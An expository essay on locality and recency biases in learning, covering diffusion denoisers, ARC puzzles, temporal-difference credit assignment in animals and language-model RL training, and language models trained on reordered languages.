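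In their most direct experiment, Lukoianov and colleagues changed the correlations in the data by adding a faint letter W to every CIFAR-10 picture, always in the same place but in a random colour each time. This gave the pixels under the letter a small part of their colour in common, however far apart they were, while the average picture stayed the same. The researchers then trained a new U-Net without attention layers. At low noise levels, its response pattern took the shape of the W instead of the tiny neighbourhood it would have been without the letter.

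They also tried to predict individual generated pictures. Their formula modifies Kamb and Ganguli's by choosing the relevant pixels with the Wiener filter instead of a square window. The table shows the average $r^2$ between each method's pictures and those of a trained U-Net.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
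| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network trained again from another random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The data-based formula did better than the square windows on all three datasets. But on digits it explained only about half of the variation, while a second network reproduced almost all of it. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also scored far lower here than the roughly 0.90 they reported for CIFAR-10. The two groups tested different networks, so the figures in their papers aren't directly comparable.

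### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are compatible if one separates the effects of locality from its source. Kamb and Ganguli's mosaics arise because a network uses only local information, whatever the reason. Lukoianov and colleagues show that a convolutional U-Net will use distant information when that helps it fit the data, so for this network locality is at most a soft bias. Some architectures impose a hard one. The other type of convolutional network in Kamb and Ganguli's tests had a receptive field of at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, and a faint letter in the training data could not have widened it.

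The data can't be the complete explanation either. An unrestricted learner given the same correlations would still copy the training pictures, because copying gives a lower training error than the Wiener filter. Lukoianov and colleagues get a local solution by assuming that the denoiser responds to its input in the same way for every picture, which makes it linear. Something in a real network or its training must therefore favour such simple solutions over copying. This preference is an inductive bias, but it needn't refer to distance. If training favours functions close to linear, or stops before the network fits every picture exactly, the correlations in the data can make the network's solution local.

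Lukoianov and colleagues put their conclusion more carefully in a revised summary of October 2025. They write that architecture influences the quality of the generated pictures, but that its main role is to capture patterns of locality already in the data.

Two later papers support the view that convolution isn't necessary. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 portraits. Starting from the same noise, all four networks generated similar faces. The faces were closer to each other than to the nearest training pictures, so the networks weren't copying those pictures. The Wiener filter, which uses only averages and pairwise correlations, predicted much of the result. When Wang and colleagues divided the pictures so that the two sets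 had different averages or variances, the networks agreed much less.

Kamb and Ganguli worked with Henry Hunt to extend their theory to transformers in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026). They found that local formulas predicted the images generated by both diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention early in training. Agreement peaked at an $r^2$ of about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. A transformer thus behaves locally at first, although its attention is global, and later departs from the local formula. This fits the experiments that Batterman and Woodward cite, in which networks learned averages and pairwise correlations before more complex statistics.

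The transformers behave locally without convolution, but this may come partly from the way gradient descent learns. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't capture biases from training, and that the only architectural bias it can capture is a restriction on information. Diffusion transformers also divide pictures into patches, so they have some built-in locality. A cleaner test would be to train the single-pixel transformer and compare its response patterns with the Wiener filter's.

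### How many pictures does a window replace?

Wang and colleagues' mathematics gives an idealised answer for linear denoisers. A learner has to estimate the correlations from a limited number $n$ of pictures. On average, the errors in these estimates have the same effect as replacing the true noise variance $\sigma^2$ with a larger value $\kappa$, which satisfies

$$\kappa-\sigma^2=\frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{s_i}{\kappa+s_i}.$$

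Here $d$ is the number of values in a picture and $s_i$ is the variance of principal component $i$. If $\kappa$ is too large, the denoiser treats fine detail as noise and pulls its estimates towards the average picture.

The formula also applies to a window if $d$ is the number of values in it. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a window of 7 by 7 pixels has 147. The table gives illustrative calculations for the simplest case, in which every component has variance 1 and the true noise variance is 0.01.

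| What the denoiser sees | Training pictures | Effective noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1,000 | 2.09 |
| Whole picture | 30,000 | 0.011 |
| 7 by 7 window | 1,000 | 0.012 |

With 1,000 pictures, the denoiser that uses the whole picture treats the slight noise as if it were stronger than the picture. It needs about 21 times as many pictures to match the window's result, the ratio of 3,072 to 147. The gap would usually be smaller for photographs, because most of their variation follows a few broad patterns. The disadvantage of a window also doesn't show up here, because the pixels in the example are uncorrelated and distant ones provide no useful information.

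Gottwald, Liu and colleagues (2026) include that cost in *Localized Diffusion Models*. They study data in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, and limit the network's inputs to a neighbourhood of adjustable radius. A larger radius requires more examples, but a smaller one leaves out useful information. Under their assumptions, the influence of variables outside the neighbourhood falls exponentially as the radius grows, while the number of inputs grows only as a power of the radius. A moderate radius therefore gave the best overall results, both in theory and in experiments on long time series.

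Gottwald and colleagues' proofs assume that somebody already knows which variables are neighbours. If nobody does, they suggest estimating the neighbourhoods from the data with existing methods and then training the local network, though they don't test this. The learner would no longer have to assume which variables are neighbours, but it would still have to assume that each variable has only a few.

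Hunt and colleagues derive how far a denoiser of Kamb and Ganguli's type can look before it starts to copy. Copying begins when the noisy pixels in its window carry enough information to identify a single training picture. With 50,000 pictures, that takes $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 15.6 bits. At high noise, each pixel provides information in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$, so a window of width $L$ provides an amount proportional to $L^2/\sigma^2$. The widest safe window therefore grows as

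$$L_c\propto\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}.$$

Going from 50,000 pictures to five billion widens this window by only about 44 per cent. A learner that only compares its window with stored examples can therefore hardly use more data as a substitute for a locality bias. Neural networks avoid this limit to the extent that they learn rules for combining information across the picture instead of looking up whole neighbourhoods.

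Such narrow windows are less of a handicap with photographs than one might expect. The width a denoiser needs to use most of the pairwise correlations also grows roughly in proportion to $\sigma$, because correlations in photographs look nearly the same at every magnification. According to Hunt and colleagues, if pictures were perfectly scale-invariant, a learner would need no more training examples for larger ones. For real photographs, the logarithm of the required number grows as the width of the picture to a power of about 0.1 to 0.3. At a power of 0.2, a learner would need roughly the square of the original number for pictures 32 times as wide. But pairwise correlations don't capture all the structure in an image. In the experiment by Fangjun Hu and colleagues with digits, a small window failed midway through generation, when the overall shape forms.

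### Grid puzzles as pictures

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, tests the same question with very few examples. It consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows two to four example grids before and after a transformation, such as a reflection or coloured cells falling to the bottom. The solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid.

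Language models usually receive the grids as text, one row after another, like the digit images stored as a string. Row length varies between grids, so a model has to work out for each grid which cells touch vertically.

Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, treated the puzzles as pictures instead. They placed each grid on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels and gave it to a vision transformer with patches of 2 by 2 pixels and separate codes for horizontal and vertical position. They compare dividing a picture into patches to a form of convolution, since it groups nearby pixels and processes every group with the same weights. A patch can have up to 10,000 colour combinations, compared with ten colours for a single cell, and this variety makes it harder for the network to memorise the training puzzles.

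The network had just 18 million weights and learned only from ARC data, consisting of about 400,000 pairs of grids for 400 training puzzles. For each new puzzle, it trained for about another minute on the few examples shown and on altered copies of them. It solved 54.5 per cent of the test puzzles in the original collection, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4 per cent, about the reported human average. Both scores were well above those of earlier models trained only on ARC.

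Locality was one of several assumptions behind this result. The researchers also enlarged and moved the grids at random, and during the extra training they flipped and rotated them and swapped their colours. This teaches the network that many puzzles work the same way in any position, orientation or colour. A vision transformer alone wasn't enough. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) had already found that information about two-dimensional position greatly improved performance, but Hu, Cy and colleagues point out that its networks only learned individual training puzzles and couldn't solve new ones.

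General language models have since done much better. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *GPT-5.6 Series* a score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original collection. The two scores come from different puzzles, but they leave little doubt that a strong solver doesn't need an architecture designed for two-dimensional grids. These models may have learned about rows, shapes and neighbours from vast amounts of other data, and they can use far more computation on each puzzle. The small vision network reached the human average on the original puzzles without that outside data, but its designers had built some of that knowledge into it.

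## How do agents use nearness in time to learn from reward?

An agent that learns from reward has to work out which of its earlier actions caused the reward. Most such agents rely on the recency heuristic, usually through *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton published in 1988. After every step, the agent compares what it now expects with what it expected a moment earlier and learns from the difference, without waiting for the final outcome.

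### Prediction errors and traces

The *value* of a state, $V$, is the total reward the agent expects from that state on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one. The prediction error at step $t$ is

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at that step, $S_t$ the state the agent leaves and $S_{t+1}$ the state it enters. Suppose the agent leaves a state it valued at 0.5, gets no reward, and enters one it values at 0.8. The error is $0.99\times0.8-0.5$, or about 0.29, so the value of the old state was too low.

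TD(0), the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, corrects only the value of the state the agent has just left. In a corridor of ten rooms with a reward at the end, the first walk changes only the value of the last room, and the second walk also changes the value of the room before it. The value of the first room doesn't change until the tenth walk.

An *eligibility trace* speeds this up. It is a number for each state that records how recently the agent was there. At every step, the agent does the following:

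1. Multiply all traces by $\gamma\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. Add 1 to the trace of the current state.
3. Compute the prediction error.
4. Change the value of every state by the error times the state's trace, times a small step size.

A state that the agent visited $k$ steps ago, and not since, therefore gets credit with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.9$, the weight is 0.32 after 10 steps and 0.003 after 50. In the corridor, the first walk now changes the values of all ten rooms, and the first room's value changes 35 per cent as much as the last room's.

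This decay is exponential, like the correlations in the row of spins. If the agent takes one step per second, a door that closed a week ago has a weight of about $10^{-30{,}000}$, effectively zero. The agent can still learn about the door because the trace passes on prediction errors, not only rewards. If the agent can tell from every state in between how long ago the door closed, the lamp's value can move back through these states over many repetitions, much like Hume's chain of contiguous causes. If those states look the same whether or not the door closed, the value can't reach the door this way.

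### Why recency helps the algorithm

The usual argument for the heuristic is that causes tend to come shortly before their effects. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, found a different reason, which comes from the mathematics of temporal-difference learning. They let the weight of a prediction error depend on its delay in any way at all, so the agent corrects $V(S_t)$ towards

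$$\hat G_t=V(S_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}h_i\,\gamma^i\,\delta_{t+i}.$$

The traces above give a delay of $i$ steps the weight $h_i=\lambda^i$. The *weak recency heuristic* requires only that the weights $h_i$ are never negative and never increase with the delay. The *strong recency heuristic* requires them to stay positive and decrease with every step of delay.

Daley and colleagues rewrite the sum as a mixture of *n-step returns*. An n-step return adds up $n$ actual rewards and then uses the agent's own prediction for everything later. Its weight in the mixture is $c_n=h_{n-1}-h_n$, so it is negative exactly where the weights $h$ increase. On average, a full update towards the n-step return leaves at most $\gamma^n$ of the largest error in the agent's values. For a mixture whose weights add up to one, the corresponding limit is

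$$\beta=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}|c_n|\,\gamma^n.$$

The values converge to the correct ones if $\beta$ is below 1 and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The table shows this for $\gamma=0.9$ when only the first two prediction errors count.

| Weights on the two errors | Weights on the 1-step and 2-step returns | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.86 |
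| 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 1.05 | −0.05 and 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 1.67 |

Without negative weights, $\beta$ cannot exceed $\gamma$, so every method that satisfies the weak heuristic converges. A slight violation only slows learning, but a large one removes the guarantee of convergence.

Daley and colleagues also give an example in which learning diverges. Two states never give reward, so the correct value of both is zero. At each step, the agent stays where it is with probability 0.4 and switches to the other state with probability 0.6. It corrects each state's value using the prediction error from one step later instead of the immediate one.

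Suppose the agent starts with values of 1 and −1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The average prediction error on leaving the first state is $0.9\times(0.4-0.6)-1=-1.18$, which would correctly lower its value. On leaving the second state it is $+1.18$. But the delayed rule gives the first state the error of whichever state comes next, which is usually the second. The average correction is $0.9\times(0.6-0.4)\times1.18$, or about $+0.21$, so the first state's value rises and the second's falls. With a step size of 0.1, both values move away from zero by about 2 per cent per round of updates, and after 100 rounds they are about eight times their starting size. The same happens whenever the two states start with different values.

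### What the theorems leave open

These results justify recency by how the algorithm works, without any claim about the world. The two states contain no rewards, so they contain no causes of rewards. Learning fails because the agent corrects its predictions with other predictions and applies the corrections in the wrong place. An agent that learned only from complete outcomes would not have this problem. The weak heuristic also allows near and distant events to count equally, and rules out only weights that increase with delay.

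The theorems also give little support to smooth decay. Daley and colleagues tested three patterns of weights on a random walk along 19 states, with a reward of −1 at one end and +1 at the other. One pattern decreased at every step, and the others stayed level for several steps between drops. They chose $\lambda$ so that $\beta$ was the same for all three. With small step sizes, the patterns performed almost equally well, but with large ones the stepped patterns had lower errors. Patterns that cut off all credit after 10 or 20 steps did worse than one with no cut-off, whose long tail carries some credit far back in time.

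A long tail might seem to make learning noisier, since more random events affect each update. Daley and colleagues prove that for a fixed $\beta$, the variance is at most

$$\Big(\frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest covariance between any two prediction errors. With $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is $\kappa$ for TD(0), about $84\kappa$ for traces with $\lambda=0.9$, and $10{,}000\kappa$ for an agent that uses only complete outcomes. They call the bound rather loose, but it doesn't depend on how long the tail is.

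Daley and colleagues accept that in some environments a different pattern would work better, such as one that peaks at a known delay. They think using such patterns will probably require a new kind of learning signal.

### How far back does one reward reach in people?

After a single reward in the corridor, TD(0) has changed only the value of the last state before the goal, while an eligibility trace has changed the values of earlier states too. In *One-shot learning and behavioral eligibility traces in sequential decision making*, Lehmann, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this difference to test whether people use something like eligibility traces.

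Participants saw a picture on a screen and pressed one of two buttons, which led to another picture, until they reached a goal. In the first round, the program secretly let any three presses lead to the goal. It then fixed what the buttons did to match the presses each participant had made. For example, if someone had pressed the left button two steps before the goal, only the left button led towards the goal from that picture afterwards.

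In the second round, half of the participants came back to the picture two steps before the goal. A learner without a trace would choose at random there, because the one reward it had received would not yet have affected its choices that far from the goal. These participants repeated their earlier choice in 85 per cent of cases. Other groups behaved similarly when sounds or screen positions replaced the pictures.

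The participants' pupils also widened more at this point than in the first round. To test whether familiarity was the reason, the researchers showed recorded sequences to other people, who pressed buttons without controlling what came next. This group did not show the difference two steps before the goal.

Lehmann and colleagues then fitted learning models to all the choices. The best-fitting values of $\lambda$ were 0.81 for pictures, 0.96 for sounds and 0.69 for positions. When they measured the decay in seconds instead of steps, the time constant was about 10 seconds. If the decay is exponential, an action keeps 37 per cent of its weight after 10 seconds and 0.2 per cent after a minute.

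The experiment can't show whether the memory fades with time or with each new event, because the researchers did not systematically vary the pauses. They also note that a person who mentally replayed the first round after reaching the goal would behave the same way. The result rules out learning that moves credit back one step at a time, but not every alternative to a fading trace.

### Food, shocks and the time between rewards

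Rats can connect events much more than 10 seconds apart. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some of the rats later became ill, and others got an electric shock. The ill rats then avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. Other experiments from that period found that rats avoid a flavour even if the illness begins hours after they taste it. A trace with a time constant of 10 seconds would shrink to about $10^{-156}$ in one hour.

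These rats were biased toward linking certain kinds of events, and the delay they tolerated between events depended on the kind. This suits their environment, where bad food can take hours to cause illness but a painful surface hurts at once. A single recency curve for all events would not fit both cases.

Closeness in time is not always enough for learning either. In 1968, Robert Rescorla kept the probability of a shock during a tone the same across groups of rats, but varied how often shocks came without the tone. Rats that got shocks only during the tone learned to fear it. When shocks were equally likely with and without the tone, the rats showed little or no fear of it, although tone and shock had coincided just as often. The rats' fear depended on whether the tone changed the chance of a shock, which is closer to Hume's constant union than to his contiguity. Temporal-difference learning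 can explain this result, because the box where the rats got shocks itself comes to predict them, so a shock during the tone causes no extra prediction error.

A recent result is harder to explain in this way. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played a short tone to thirsty mice and gave them sugar water about a second later. This delay was the same for all the mice, but the gap between one reward and the next tone ranged from 30 seconds to an hour. The table shows how many pairings the mice needed before they began to lick when they heard the tone. The last column is the product of the other two.

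| Gap between trials | Pairings needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When pairings were up to 10 minutes apart, the mice learned in about the same total time however many pairings they had. Nine out of ten pairings in the 60-second group therefore added nothing to learning. The rule failed when pairings were one hour apart, where it predicted that the mice would learn after 1.3 pairings.

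Several checks point to the time between rewards as the cause. Mice with 60-second gaps but only six pairings a day learned no faster per pairing than those with fifty. When only half of the tones brought a reward, eight of the ten mice learned, and they needed about 45 rewards instead of 94, although the tones came as often as before. Extra chocolate milk between trials slowed learning about sugar water only a little, so the mice seemed to track each kind of reward largely separately.

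Burke and colleagues explain the results with a model that looks backwards. At each reward, the mouse updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before a reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to turn this into an estimate of how often a reward follows the tone:

$$p(\text{reward}\mid\text{tone})=p(\text{tone}\mid\text{reward})\,\frac{p(\text{reward})}{p(\text{tone})}.$$

The calculation makes sense only if all its terms cover the same period of the past. If that period is one hour, each reward must count ten times as much when there are 6 rewards as when there are 60, so learning per reward grows in proportion to the time between rewards.

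This model fitted the licking better than the version of temporal-difference learning that the researchers tested. The step size in temporal-difference learning could be made to depend on the gap, but they consider that ad hoc. Many neuroscientists think that the brain chemical dopamine signals prediction errors, and in these mice the dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule as the licking. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports a related effect. Mice ran along a virtual corridor for sugar water, and their dopamine response at the start was larger when the gaps between runs were long.

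In the study by Burke and colleagues, the tone always came about a second before the reward, but the speed of learning differed twentyfold between trials spaced 30 seconds apart and trials spaced 10 minutes apart. This shows that closeness between cause and effect doesn't determine how fast an animal learns. The study doesn't test how far back mice can assign credit, because it didn't vary the delay between tone and reward.

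### One reward for a long answer

Language models trained to reason have an extreme form of the credit problem. A model writes its reasoning in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and often gets a single reward at the end for a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 uses an average of about 23,000 tokens on problems from a hard mathematics contest, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models. Models that use tools over many turns routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

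*Group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, makes no assumption about which tokens matter. The model writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, every token from first to last gets a credit of 0.75 in a correct answer and −0.25 in a wrong one.

Equal credit can work because a phrase that is equally common in correct and wrong answers gains nothing on average, but averaging out the noise takes many answers. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter outputs. In a long task, one wrong use of a tool gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it.

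The older method, *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), usually does favour recent tokens. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text so far. A token's credit is the sum of the prediction errors that follow it, where an error $k$ tokens later has weight $\lambda^k$. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers commonly set $\gamma$ to 1 to avoid penalising long answers, which leaves $\lambda$ as the only source of decay. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.95 as a common default for $\lambda$.

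With this setting, very little of the final reward directly reaches the early tokens. *VAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper, points out that the reward's weight falls to $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, over 100 tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, it falls to about $5\times10^{-23}$. Earlier tokens then depend almost entirely on the value model's predictions, and if these are wrong, the reward can't correct them.

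*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), from another ByteDance team, showed that this matters in practice. Ordinary PPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95 made a model's answers shorter and worse, and the model solved only 5.6 per cent of the contest problems. The team then trained the value model before the main training began, and used $\lambda=1$ for the value model so that the final reward reached every token undiminished. With both changes, the score rose to 41.9 per cent, compared with 35.8 for GRPO.

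They kept a separate $\lambda$ for the model that writes the answers and tested four settings. The third column of the table gives the variance of the first token's credit in an 8,000-token answer, assuming that the prediction errors are independent and equally noisy. One unit is the variance of a single error.

| $\lambda$ for the writing model | Weight after 100 tokens | Variance of the credit | Problems solved, per cent |
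|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 5 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 10 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 50 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 8,000 | 29.4 |

A recency bias thus helped the writing model, though the team had removed it from the value model's training. The value model has to connect early text with a distant outcome, and once it can, a good step immediately raises the predicted reward. The writing model can then learn from this nearby change instead of the noisy final result. The evidence comes from one team and one base model, and the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to mean much.

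*VAPO* scales the range of the bias with the length $l$ of the answer by setting $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha l)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, credit typically reaches across a twentieth of the answer, and $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for 20,000. The complete method scored more than 10 points higher than the best earlier method without a value model, but it combined this change with several others.

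Adding recency to GRPO has had mixed results. *GRPO-λ* (2025) tested two kinds of trace with $\lambda=0.99$. In four comparisons with plain GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems, one kind clearly raised the average score in three and left it practically unchanged in the fourth. The other kind raised it in two and lowered it in two.

### Sending credit to distant causes

An agent can divide up a reward according to when the outcome became more likely, instead of spreading it backwards with fading weights. In 2018, Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed RUDDER, which does this with a recurrent network that reads the whole history and predicts the final reward at every step. Each action's reward is the change it causes in the prediction. If picking up a key raises the predicted reward from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent gets 0.6 at that moment, even if it opens the door a thousand steps later.

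*TPPO* (2026) uses the same idea to analyse credit in language models. The changes in value from step to step add up to the final reward minus the first prediction, so the credit given to the steps accounts for that whole difference. The table shows a made-up three-step answer that is correct and earns a reward of 1.

| Step | Prediction before | Prediction after | Credit with $\lambda=0$ | Credit with $\lambda=1$ |
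|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With $\lambda=0$, each step gets credit only for the change it caused, so the small mistake in step 2 gets negative credit. With $\lambda=1$, step 2 gets positive credit because the final answer was correct. The two settings agree on average if the predictions are accurate. If the predictions are poor, $\lambda=0$ passes their errors directly to the model. The main experiments in *TPPO* use $\lambda=1$.

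Other methods test how much a step contributed. By July 2026, Zhang had counted 56 papers with new ways to assign credit in language models. Some use the *Shapley value*, which averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. If an answer is correct only when it contains two particular steps, each gets half the credit, however far apart they are. But 20 steps have more than a million combinations, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical.

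Another approach is to return to a point in the answer and have the model continue from there several times. For an answer of 23,000 tokens, eight continuations from every token would take about 2 billion new tokens. Dividing the answer into 20 segments reduces this to about 2 million, still roughly ten times as many as eight complete answers would take. Recency is appealing partly because it requires little computation. An eligibility trace needs one extra multiplication per state and step.

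Going back and trying an alternative can also reveal what no record of past attempts contains. Zhang proves this with a hidden variable. Suppose an agent meets two kinds of web page equally often, but its records don't include the kind. It always uses tool A on one kind and tool B on the other, and always succeeds. Perhaps tool A would have worked on both kinds and tool B only on its own, or the reverse. In the first case, choosing A over B raises the average chance of success by one half, and in the second it lowers it by one half. The records are identical in both cases, so no method, including a recency rule, can recover even the sign of the credit from them. To find out, the agent would have to try the other tool on the same page.

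## Do language models learn locally predictable languages more easily?

Words come in an order, but no physical law keeps related words close together. Someone could describe a cat and a dog by alternating the letters of the two words, giving "cdaotg", and a listener who knew the rule could still recover both. If related words are usually close together, that is because of how people speak. Researchers can therefore use language to test whether a locality bias helps where physics does not require related things to be near each other.

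### Measuring how far back one has to look

The *m-local entropy* of a language is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for somebody who knows only the $m-1$ symbols before it. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, define it in a form equivalent to

$$H_m=\sum_{c}P(c)\Big(-\sum_{y}P(y\mid c)\log_2 P(y\mid c)\Big).$$

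Here $c$ runs over all sequences of $m-1$ symbols, weighted by how often they occur, and $y$ runs over the possible next symbols. $H_m$ is also the average log loss of the best predictor that uses only the previous $m-1$ symbols.

Two languages made of zeros and ones show what it measures. In one, each symbol matches the previous symbol 90 per cent of the time, and in the other, each symbol matches the one four places back equally often. A predictor with enough memory has an average loss of 0.469 bits per symbol on either language, so their overall entropy is the same apart from the first few symbols.

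| Symbols remembered | $m$ | Copying from one place back | Copying from four places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.469 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

A predictor with a memory of three symbols can do no better than chance in the second language. Universal induction would learn both languages about equally easily, because their programs differ in one small number.

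### Why do human languages keep related words close?

Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, propose that the reason is people's limited capacity for prediction. They measure a language's demands by its *predictive information*, the amount of information about the past that a predictor must use to forecast the future as well as possible:

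$$E=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(h_n-h).$$

The term $h_n$ is essentially the n-local entropy, and $h$ is the value it approaches as the memory grows. For the two tiny languages, $E$ is 0.53 and 2.12 bits. The second language is no more random than the first, but a listener has to remember four symbols instead of one.

Real languages have lower predictive information than scrambled versions of themselves. Futrell and Hahn scrambled the sounds within words in vocabulary lists from 61 languages, and the real words had lower predictive information in every language. They also studied phrases such as "the three cute cats", whose four elements can be arranged in 24 orders. Orders with lower predictive information are more common among the world's languages, with a correlation of −0.69. Saarland University (2025), where Hahn works, gives "green five the cars" as an example of an order that disrupts the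 sequence of cues a listener relies on.

The comparisons show that languages make prediction easy, but they don't show that limited memory is the cause. Futrell and Hahn note that earlier explanations attributed this ease to learners' biases. If children learn local patterns more easily, languages could become local over generations even if adults had plenty of memory.

Predictive information is the same whether a sequence is read forwards or backwards. By this measure, English with every sentence reversed should be about as easy to predict as ordinary English, even though nobody speaks a language like it.

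### English in unnatural orders

The linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors claimed in 2023 that language models learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as languages humans can learn. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission* (2024) by training small GPT-2 models on about 100 million words of English, either in the original order or in one of several unnatural orders. They treated each ordering as a separate language, trained five models on each, and compared how well the models predicted new sentences in their own language.

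| Change to each sentence | How hard to predict |
|---|---|
| A new random order every time | Hardest |
| One fixed random order for each sentence length | Next hardest |
| A fixed shuffle within windows of 10, 5 or 3 tokens | Easier the smaller the window |
| Every second token first, then the rest | Only a little harder than English |
| Part or all of the sentence reversed | Only a little harder than English |
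| Verb ending moved four tokens or words later | Almost the same as English |

The top row is not a fair comparison. Ten different words can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, so choosing an order at random adds 21.8 bits to a ten-word sentence that no learner could predict. The other changes are reversible and add no randomness. Their ranking mostly follows how far they separate neighbouring words, rather than whether humans could speak the language.

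In a closer look at the verb endings, the models did predict the ending better when it came right after the verb than when they had to count four places. But the two cases differ in distance as well as in the kind of rule. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports that Tim Hunter found a confound in the study's design, and that his re-analysis leaves open whether rules based on counting are harder for models than rules based on phrases.

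In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. They argue that the others were harder because they are random or more complex. A shuffle that depends on sentence length amounts to many different languages, one for each length. Bowers and Mitchell are disputing the claim that models share human biases, but their objection also matters for locality, because this shuffle does more than separate neighbours.

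Experiments with other languages have given mixed results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, compared 12 languages with shuffled versions. The natural version was easier to learn in every case but one, and shuffling within smaller windows again added less difficulty. The exception was Italian with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped, which was easier than ordinary Italian by a margin small enough to be chance. They suggest that shuffles based on sentence length are harder partly because the length is not yet available to a model that processes the sentence from left to right.

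Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no general preference for natural languages. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The natural version was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, while reversing whole sentences did so in only two, as one would expect if locality matters. However, swapping neighbours was also the most consistently harmful change, ahead of shuffling whole sentences, which disrupts locality far more. Ziv and colleagues used a different tokenization and training schedule from Kallini and colleagues, and they acknowledge that such choices could change the direction of the results.

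Even the effect of reversal on learning is not entirely settled. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 model reached a final loss of 0.83 on natural text but 1.81 on reversed text. The experiment trained only one model per language, so it is weak evidence compared with the work of Kallini and colleagues, who trained five.

### The same newspaper text in 124 orders

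Someya and colleagues replaced the vague scale from possible to impossible with m-local entropy. They took about 200,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, roughly 5 million tokens, and made 123 reordered versions. Every reordering was reversible, so each original sentence corresponds to exactly one reordered sentence with the same probability, and the total entropy stays the same. Because the reorderings also kept the length of each sentence, the average entropy per token given everything before it stays the same too. A perfect predictor would have the same log loss on the original text and all 123 reorderings.

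The table gives their estimates of the 4-local entropy. The last column is an illustrative calculation of the number of bits needed to specify the order used for a 21-token sentence.

| Order of the tokens | 4-local entropy | Bits to list the order |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 | 0 |
| Reversed | 2.98 | A short rule |
| Shuffled within windows of 3 | 3.68 | 18 |
| Every second token first | 3.76 | A short rule |
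| Shuffled within windows of 7 | 4.03 | 37 |
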